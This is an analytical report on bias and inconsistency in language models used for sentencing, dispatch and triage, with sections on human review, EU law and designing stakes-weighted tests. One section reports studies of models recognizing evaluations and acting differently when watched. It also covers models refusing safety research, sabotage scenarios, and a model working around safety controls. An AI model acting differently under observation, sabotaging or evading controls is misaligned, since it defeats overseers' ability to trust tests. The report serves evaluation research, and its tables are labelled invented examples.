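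The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let *f* be the chance of a flip, *h* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that harm a review would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review in the same units. The review is worth its cost when *rfh* > *c*, or

*f* > *c* / (*rh*).

If a review costs 0.1 units and prevents half the harm, a minor case should go to a person only when the chance that the model's judgment flips is above 20%. For a grave case, the threshold is 0.04%. People should therefore review nearly all grave cases, but only those minor cases that are close.

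The result depends heavily on the figure of 500, and choosing that figure is itself a value judgment. The totals also leave out the harm from decisions that are stable but wrong.

### Applying the three views to courts, dispatch and triage

The three views of how stakes affect bias suggest different rules. If models are more biased in the gravest decisions, agencies should keep them out of those decisions. If bias shrinks where the facts leave little choice, agencies can rely on models in clear cases, especially serious ones. If bias is concentrated in close calls, people should decide those cases at every level of severity.

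In sentencing, courts can easily keep models out of the gravest decisions, because the charge shows in advance which defendants face death or life in prison. Few defendants do, so courts would give up fairly little by following this rule. But the best argument for it is the harm a single error would do, since no experiment has shown that models become more biased as crimes become more serious.

Relying on models in serious, clear cases works where a statute fixes the sentence, but works badly where the law allows a wide range of terms. Referring close cases is also harder when the decision is the length of a prison term. A case can be near the line between prison and probation, but almost every prison term is a close call between one month and the next, so a court would have to decide how much disagreement between runs it could tolerate. Runs can differ enormously when the answer is a number.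 In the discrimination case that Liu gave to five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded damages of anywhere from $20 million to $325 million, and the difference in the employer's prestige explains only part of that range.

Excluding models from the most serious emergency dispatch calls would be a mistake. Models would no longer handle violent calls, in which Guey and colleagues found almost no bias, but would still handle ambiguous ones. Such a rule would also be hard to apply, because nobody knows how serious a call is until someone has classified it.

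Both of the other rules would let a model classify a stabbing and send an ambiguous call to a person. In one ambiguous call from the audit, a man with a backpack had stood near a monument for half an hour. When he appeared to be Muslim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by an average of 1.7 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin. Waiting for a reviewer is dangerous if the backpack might hold a bomb, so a center could act on the higher of the disputed priorities while a person checks. However, this would send police more quickly to people who have done nothing wrong.

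In medical triage, an agency can't exclude emergencies, because the model is there to find them. Relying on clear facts is also risky if doctors decide what counts as clear, since Claude Opus gave inconsistent answers about an asthma attack that physicians found clear. A service that ran that case several times would have seen the answers differ and could have referred it to a nurse. Someone asking a chatbot at home may have no nurse to turn to, so the safer default is the more urgent of the two answers, though this would send more people to emergency departments.

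Referring close cases does best in dispatch and triage, provided that "close" means close for the model. But this rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do. An agency that follows the formula above would require less disagreement to refer a possible heart attack than to refer a sore throat.

### What happens when a person reviews the decision

Referring a decision to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer does better than the model, and people have many of the same biases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites experiments in which judges or jurors showed anchoring, framing effects and bias against people outside their own group. It also describes Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis of bail decisions. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, but they tended to release high-risk people whose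 current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A computer model trained to predict the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it left out some of their inconsistency.

The evidence on sympathy is mixed. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges in the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, repeated a different experiment with GPT-5, and neither the human judges nor GPT-5 favored the more sympathetic party.

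Reviewers may also defer to the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
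|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group that could see ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and 84.9% in the group with error-free suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

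*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its answer is harder to check. This is a serious problem for referring close cases to a reviewer, who can rarely prove the model wrong when the facts support either answer. The review also reports that the system's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

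Judges seem to defer less. *Man and machine* describes the first randomized field trial of a risk assessment tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, though in some of those cases they must have already agreed with it. Their decisions were no more or less accurate about reoffending than those of judges who didn't see it. The review found little sign of over-reliance in other studies, and one of them, by Stevenson and Doleac, suggests that judges paid less attention to the advice over time.

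Judges did not always make fairer decisions when they ignored a tool's advice. In a study of Virginia sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted when judges departed from the tool's recommendation, and that these departures meant longer sentences for Black defendants. But Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges who overrode an algorithm outperformed it, apparently by giving weight to violent charges and aggravating facts. Less successful judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

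The tools studied in courts produce a score or a short recommendation. A language model can also write a persuasive argument, which may be harder to disregard, so the court results may understate its influence on decisions. The experiments with clinicians may overstate the risk, because researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do with a bad recommendation.

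One way to limit deference is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. But they would then have to read the whole file, which would use up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Bias that hides a close case

Another weakness of referral is that the reviewer sees only the cases that look close from the model's behavior. Suppose the relevant facts put a case exactly at the threshold for prison, so a model would jail a white defendant half the time. In the threshold model, a mild racial pull of 0.5 raises a Black defendant's chance of prison to 62%. Two runs of his file would still disagree 47% of the time, so a reviewer would probably see it. A pull of 3 raises his chance to 95%, and two runs would disagree only 9% of the time. The white defendant's file would often go to a person, while the Black defendant's would usually go through as a clear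 case for prison.

Strong bias is therefore the most likely to escape review. But bias can also push a clear case toward the decision threshold, where a reviewer will notice it.

An agency can guard against hidden cases by also sending reviewers a random sample of the cases that looked clear. If 1% of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Reviewers still have to recognize the error, and they are less likely to do so if they know the model was confident.

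### Changing what the model reads

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant factors is the easiest remedy, but a weak one. Guey and colleagues instructed every model to base the priority "exclusively on what happened," what was happening now and whether there was a suspect or danger, yet the bias in ambiguous calls still appeared. Choosing a different model may achieve more. Averaged over all the calls, a demographic detail changed the priority assigned by DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.269 levels and by Llama 4 Maverick by 0.033. But the steadier model isn't necessarily better, because the audit did not measure whether the priorities were correct.

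Removing the detail is more dependable. If a file doesn't mention race, the two versions of a matched pair are identical, and only repeat-run variation remains. This may also help human reviewers. According to *Man and machine*, laboratory studies tend to overstate how well people predict because they give people only relevant facts in a consistent form, whereas judges work from police reports, victim statements and other noisier material.

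It is hard to decide which details to remove. A neighborhood or a way of speaking can reveal race even after someone deletes explicit mentions of it, and the models Hofmann and colleagues tested reacted to dialect alone. Some details are irrelevant to one decision and necessary for another. Police need a suspect's description to find him, so a dispatch center would have to hide the description from the model that sets the priority but still pass it to the officers. A patient's sex may be irrelevant to how much pain relief the patient deserves but relevant to the diagnosis.

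An agency that deletes data on race can't check whether its decisions differ by race, so it would do better to store that data separately. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to let organizations that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data for detecting and correcting bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

Restating the facts in a standard form also removes differences in wording, as stating both probabilities did in FrameBench-HPS. For an emergency call, the form might cover what is happening, whether anyone is hurt and whether the suspect is still there. But the person who fills it in can pass on their own bias in neutral language. A call-taker who distrusts a man because of his clothes, for example, may write "suspicious behavior." A model that fills in the form could do the same. Forms also leave out any fact that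 their designers didn't anticipate, which may be the one that makes a case unusual.

The remaining remedy is to run matched versions of each real case and refer the case to a person when the model's answers differ. This can uncover close cases that strong bias hides. In the example with a racial pull of 3, six runs of the Black defendant's file would produce differing answers about 25% of the time. Using the same amount of computing, three runs of his file and three of a version that describes him as white would produce them about 89% of the time.

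A disagreement may reflect only variation between repeated runs rather than an effect of race. Either is a good reason for a person to review the case, so the distinction hardly matters when deciding whom to refer.

The main drawback is that the method requires many versions of each case. Changing Hu and colleagues' 155 extralegal factors one at a time would take 156 runs per case, and testing every combination of just ten yes-or-no factors would take 1,024. An agency would have to choose a few factors, and the method can't detect the influence of the rest. It also adds to the reviewers' work, since at the flip rates in the table above, testing one matched pair per case would send them about 400 of the 10,000 minor decisions.

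### What European law requires

The EU AI Act regulates many of these uses as high-risk. Its Annex III covers systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers systems that classify emergency calls, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits.

These categories depend on the field in which people use a system, only roughly on how grave a case is, and not on how close it is. The European Commission interprets them in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The high-risk examples in its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a system that drafts decisions in small claims, or payment orders when nobody disputes the debt, even though an undisputed debt is about as minor and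 clear as a legal matter can be. Annex III has no entry for a chatbot that advises someone on investing their savings, although that decision may be both grave and close.

A system can remain in the category even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists a tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call-taker to signs of danger. But the Commission would exempt some systems that a judge uses only after drafting a decision, such as one that points out facts the judge overlooked without suggesting how to resolve them. A judge who drafts the decision first is also less likely to defer to the model.

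*Article 15*, in the European Commission's official text, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to perform consistently, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The article sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't require separate figures for close cases.

*Article 14*, in the same official text, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and override its output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, which would allow a provider to require more review for graver or closer cases. The system must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. The physicians' trial suggests that awareness isn't enough, since even physicians trained in AI did worse when the advice was wrong.

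Neither duty applied in December 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems* reports that triage systems can qualify as medical devices under the draft guidelines, so some may fall under the 2028 date. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities, which would include most courts and police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

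Recital 61 of the EU AI Act states that AI may support judges' decisions but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals explain a law but don't create duties of their own, and a judge who signs whatever the model drafts could claim to satisfy this one.

Providers also lack an agreed way to show that a system is consistent enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

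## How to design tests weighted toward high stakes

No one has yet run an experiment that varies severity, closeness and an irrelevant factor together. A provider could run one to show how consistent its system is. Suppose a model advises prosecutors on whether to charge a suspect. The provider could test it as follows.

1. Fix the governing rule. The instructions might tell the model to recommend a charge if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the suspect did it, whatever the crime. Severity then gives no reason to answer differently, as in the paired dilemmas that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote.
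2. Write each case at several levels of severity. The same paragraph of evidence (a witness saw the suspect leave the building at dusk, and his phone was nearby) can serve for a theft, a robbery and a murder.
3. At each level, write clear and close versions by changing the evidence, not the crime. Then check in a pilot that the cases are close for the model. A case counts as close if adding or removing one modest piece of evidence changes the model's usual answer.
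4. Turn every version into a matched pair that differs only in the suspect's race.
5. Make another copy with a harmless change, such as one synonym, and another with a change that should alter the answer, such as a solid alibi.
6. Submit every prompt at least twice, each time in a new conversation.

Experimenters shouldn't rely only on their own sense of which crimes are worse. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier human ratings to sort descriptions of wrongdoing into six levels of severity.

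For the harmless change, a synonym is a safer control than a negation, because a model that overlooks a "not" has misread the question, which reveals little about the stability of its values. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) reworded 14 ethical dilemmas by adding "not" and similar constructions, and adjusted the scores so that a consistent model would get the same result each time. Some models endorsed an action 80–97% of the time even when asked whether someone should *not* take it.

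The alibi guards against mistaking rigidity for stability. Tennant and colleagues included a similar control, adding a new and relevant fact that argued against the model's first answer. On a scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), the models' answers shifted by as much as 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas. In the riskier dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's answers shifted by only 0.15 points on average when the new fact favored acting. A low flip rate in the riskier dilemmas could partly mean that the model no longer responded to arguments for acting.

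### The measures, with invented data

The table shows invented results for such a test. To keep the table short, every clear case has too little evidence for a charge.

| Crime and type of case | Charge recommended, white suspect | Charge recommended, Black suspect | Flip rate, race changed | Flip rate, synonym changed | Repeat-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, clear | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
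| Robbery, clear | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Murder, clear | 2% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Theft, close | 50% | 58% | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Robbery, close | 50% | 64% | 31% | 16% | 15% |
| Murder, close | 50% | 70% | 40% | 19% | 18% |

In close murder cases, the model's recommendation differs in 40% of pairs of files that differ by race. Two runs of an identical file disagree 18% of the time, so changing race adds 22 percentage points. Changing a synonym adds at most one point, so the model isn't just reacting to any edit. The next table gives the other measures.

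| Measure (invented data) | Clear cases | Close cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate minus repeat-run variation, for theft, robbery and murder | 1, 2 and 3 points | 10, 16 and 22 points |
| Slope of that difference, per level of severity | 1 point | 6 points |
| Growth in the racial gap from theft to murder, in percentage points | 2 | 12 |
| Growth in the racial gap from theft to murder, in log-odds | 0.53 | 0.52 |

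Without the subtraction, the slope for close cases would be nine points per level, because the model's answers also become less repeatable as the crimes get worse. The slope also depends on which levels the experimenter chose. Leaving out robbery would double it from six points to 12, so a report should also give the result at each level.

The last two rows measure the interaction between severity and race, which is how much the effect of race changes as severity rises. In percentage points, the racial gap grows six times as much in close cases as in clear ones. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds multiplier), it grows about equally in both, because moving from theft to murder raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.7 in each. In the threshold model, severity has strengthened the bias itself.

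In these data, race either decides a case or has no effect on it. Small shifts in many cases would barely show up as excess flips, so a report should also include how often the model recommends charging people of each race.

The total effect in practice depends on how often each kind of case occurs and how much harm a wrong decision does. Suppose that 10,000 real decisions include 9,000 thefts, 950 robberies and 50 murders, and that four-fifths of the cases at each level are clear. Suppose also that a changed decision does 1 unit of harm for a theft, 10 for a robbery and 200 for a murder. Race would then change about 252 theft decisions, 46 robbery decisions and 3 murder decisions. The harm would be 252, 456 and 680 units, for a total of 1,388. Race would change 3% of the 10,000 decisions, although the simple average of the six excess flip rates is 9%. Murders are 0.5% of the decisions but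 account for about half of the harm, which neither percentage shows.

Averaging can also create a pattern that isn't there. Wasson and colleagues had five models choose the worse of two wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of cruelty, at each of the six levels of severity and with the two options in either order. Averaged over all 12 combinations, four models' choices fitted a consistent ranking of moral principles. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of their rankings in the separate combinations. Reversing the order of the options at a given level of severity changed the ranking, or whether there was a consistent one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Experimenters should therefore calculate each measure within a level before combining levels.

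A worst-case measure avoids averaging, but chance variation biases it upward. Elkins and Chun ran each dilemma in four wordings, 30 times per wording, and scored it by the difference between the highest and lowest endorsement rates. They called a model robust if the difference was below 0.2. A model with a 50% chance of endorsing an action under every wording would score about 0.19 from chance alone. The average score in their study was 0.52, so chance doesn't explain the overall result, but it could push a perfectly steady model above the 0.2 cutoff on an evenly balanced dilemma.

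### How many cases a test needs

The next table gives the number of independent matched pairs needed at each of two severity levels to tell their flip rates apart. It assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Flip rates to tell apart | Pairs needed at each level |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 435 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
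| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 |

The number of pairs needed to detect a doubling in the flip rate rises quickly as flips become rarer. A test with 100 pairs per stakes level would usually miss a doubling from 2% to 4%. Finding no flips is also weak evidence of stability, since zero flips in 300 pairs can't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%.

These are minimum figures for comparing raw flip rates. Subtracting repeat-run variation can roughly double them, because that variation has to be estimated too, with its own error. Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. If race shifts the recommendation by four points on average, and by four points more for murder than for theft, measuring that difference as precisely as the average shift takes four times as many cases. Using the same evidence at every level of stakes reduces the number needed, because some of the differences between cases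 cancel out.

Running a few scenarios many times doesn't solve the problem. Let *k* be the number of scenarios and *m* the number of times the experimenter runs each pair. If the true effect of race varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of *s*, and a single run of a pair adds random noise with a standard deviation of *e*, the standard error of the average effect is

√[(*s*² + *e*²/*m*) / *k*].

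More runs per scenario shrink only the second term. Suppose *s* is 10 points, *e* is 40 points, and the experiment is limited to 420 runs. Fourteen scenarios with 30 runs each give a standard error of 3.3 points, while 420 scenarios with one run each give 2.0. Even unlimited runs of the 14 scenarios would only reduce the error to 2.7. Using 210 scenarios with two runs each gives 2.1, so the repeats needed to measure repeat-run variation reduce precision only slightly.

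Elkins and Chun collected 39,975 decisions from 23 models, but the confidence interval for their average score runs from 0.42 to 0.63, far wider than it would be if the decisions were independent. Zhang and colleagues calculated their confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, which keeps related answers together. Their flip rate of 32.4% has an interval of 30.5% to 34.4%, so their 6,644 comparisons provide about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi likewise warn that repeated sampling is no substitute for more scenarios written independently by people.

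### Whether to weight the test toward grave cases

Weighting a test toward high stakes concentrates effort where errors do the most harm. Survey statisticians estimate a total most precisely by making each group's share of the sample proportional to the group's weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. Here the weight is frequency times harm. In the invented example, the best test of total harm would devote about 40% of its cases to murder, a third to robbery and just over a quarter to theft. A test that copied real use would include one murder in every 200 cases and provide almost no information about murder cases.

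But even this calculation leaves a sizeable share of the test for theft, because small harms add up when there are thousands of them. The split also depends on the harm figures. Someone who thought a wrong murder charge was 2,000 times as bad as a wrong theft charge, instead of 200, would devote most of the test to murder.

Weighting a test heavily toward high stakes makes it harder to measure how stability changes with the stakes. A test with 900 pairs about murder and 100 about theft measures the difference in stability between them no more precisely than a test with 180 pairs of each. With no pairs about theft, the experimenter can't measure that difference.

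A test with only grave cases can also make a model look more stable than it is. In the invented data, a developer who used only the clear murder cases would report a flip rate of 5%, while the close ones would give 40%. A reader who knew only that the test was about murder couldn't tell which cases it used. A developer could choose the clear cases without meaning to mislead, since dramatic crimes with overwhelming evidence are easy to write.

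A developer can meet both aims by including a minimum number of clear and close cases at every level of stakes, enough to detect a slope that would matter, and putting the remaining effort into grave cases. Most of that effort should go to close grave cases, because errors there are both frequent and harmful. The developer should publish the results for each group so that people who disagree about the harm figures can apply their own.

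### Models that recognize a test

Real murder files are scarce. If 50 of every 10,000 decisions involve murder, collecting 1,140 murder files would take 228,000 decisions. Experimenters therefore invent files, which a model may recognize as tests.

If a model recognizes tests more often at some severity levels than at others, this could distort the measured relationship between severity and bias. Suppose race shifts a model's recommendations by 20 points in both theft and murder cases, but the model recognizes half of the murder files and none of the theft files as tests, and treats the races equally in the files it recognizes. The measured gap would be 20 points for theft and 10 for murder, so bias would seem to fall with severity, as the liberation hypothesis predicts.

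Models may be more likely to recognize a test as a test when the stakes are high. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. When the tasks were ordinary coding, the models could barely distinguish the simulation from real sessions, and the best of them was right 62% of the time. But when the simulation gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they found it more test-like than real work. Souly and colleagues conclude that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because there are many high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform in real life yet. They add that a model might be equally suspicious of a real task of this kind, in which case the test would still predict its behavior.

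Adding realistic details may not do much to keep a model from recognizing a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, reports that recognition depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. A prosecutor's file that asks for the kind of recommendation the model already makes every day is therefore a better test than a much more detailed one in which the model alone decides whether a man dies.

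Models have already spoiled some tests of extreme behavior by recognizing them as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, states that the model openly speculated about being under evaluation in about 9% of the scenarios in the main automated test. It did so often enough to "largely invalidate" three sets of mostly handwritten scenarios. These were designed to elicit blackmail, an attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic did not publish the full results because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behavior in real extreme situations.

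It is less certain how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

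According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that recognizes a test may try to pass it, but it may also comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to depend on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that the effects of manipulating recognition have differed in size and direction between models. Experimenters therefore can't correct a flip rate by assuming that recognition always makes a model look better.

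Searching a model's answers for remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects a test, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity. Given a random test prompt and a random ordinary conversation, a simple measure of that activity picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at most about 6% of any model's answers gave even a weak sign of suspicion, and those answers were mostly not to the prompts that looked most test-like internally. The internal measure may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions and casual chats differ in many ways.

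Measuring recognition separately at each severity level is more useful. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an AI judge compare a test transcript with a real one and records how often the judge picks the test as more realistic. A rate near 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. If the rate were 45% for thefts and 15% for murders, the experimenter should not trust a slope between them. Souly and colleagues also asked the tested model afterward whether it had been in an evaluation.

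### Graders and uncertain answers

The simplest way to avoid errors by AI graders is to have the model under test choose from a fixed list, so no grader has to interpret its answer. When answers are free text, the grader's judgments may shift with severity too. One of the largest effects in CONTEXTADAPT disappeared under one of its three graders.

Even a grader with no such tendency will report a flip in 9.5% of the pairs whose real answers are the same if it mislabels 5% of yes-or-no answers at random. Repeated runs contain the same kind of error, so subtracting the variation between them removes most of the problem. This fails if the grader makes more errors for one severity level or one race than for another. Experimenters should have people check a sample from every level, and hide the case from the grader when it can score the answer without it. Tennant and colleagues had two people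 check 50 answers per model. The AI grader gave exactly the same score as the people 86% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 94% of the time.

"Uncertain" answers can inflate a flip rate, as they did in FrameBench-HPS, but they can also hide instability. A model that answered "uncertain" in every murder case would have a flip rate of zero. If models hedge more as cases become more serious, their judgments will appear to become more stable.

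Refusals have a similar effect. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but two of their four models often refused to do the safety research at all, and those refusals left no opportunity for sabotage. A report should give the share of uncertain answers and refusals at each severity level, and count direct reversals separately from changes to or from "uncertain." The experimenter can then ask the model to choose yes or no in a second round. Dropping every pair with an uncertain answer would be a mistake, because it would remove many of the closest cases.

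### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare to detect reliably with any of these sample sizes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a test of 300 cases would have a 3% chance of including at least one such failure, and it would take about 30,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%.

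An experimenter can reduce that number by testing mainly where failures seem likely, then weighting the results by how often such cases occur. Suppose close robbery and murder files make up 1% of real use, and a model fails on 5% of them. A random sample of 1,000 files would contain about ten of these and most likely no failures. If all 1,000 files came from this group, the experimenter would expect 50 failures and could estimate fairly precisely that the group adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But this test wouldn't measure the failure rate on the other 99% of files. Even if the model handled 3,000 of those without a failure, its failure rate on them could still be 0.1%, which would make them a bigger source of failures than the group that seemed dangerous.

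For some models, experimenters can read the chance of an unusual answer directly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before writing one, and Wasson and colleagues used these probabilities instead of repeated runs. A 1-in-5,000 chance of answering "charge" would be visible without thousands of runs. The method works only if the first word determines the answer. It doesn't suit models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning can change the conclusion.

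Another approach is to measure how quickly failures decrease as cases become clearer, then extrapolate to cases where failures are too rare to observe. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Logistic and normal curves can fit the same close cases almost equally well, but where the logistic curve predicts a failure rate of 0.25%, the normal curve predicts about 0.02%. Extrapolation can suggest where to test next, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

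A deliberate search can find failures that random testing would miss. Petri, the open-source tool that Souly and colleagues adapted, has one AI system question another and lets the questioner go back and try a different approach when the first one doesn't work. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen to ordinary users. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between behavior in the final attempt, in any attempt, and on average over all attempts. Only the average resembles a failure rate, and it measures how often a determined tester causes failures rather than how often they would occur in a typical caseload.

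When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a model fails on one case in 10,000 and a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, about 99 of every 100 flags will be false. In the sabotage experiment, people checked some of the transcripts the AI grader had flagged, and all the ones they checked were false alarms. Someone has to check flagged cases before they are counted as failures.

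Real case files remain the best check on these estimates. Before a model influences any decision, a court or dispatch center could run it on closed cases with the names removed and one irrelevant factor changed. Several agencies could pool their most serious cases, since one agency may have only a few dozen. Once the system is in use, they could keep rerunning every serious case and a random sample of ordinary ones.
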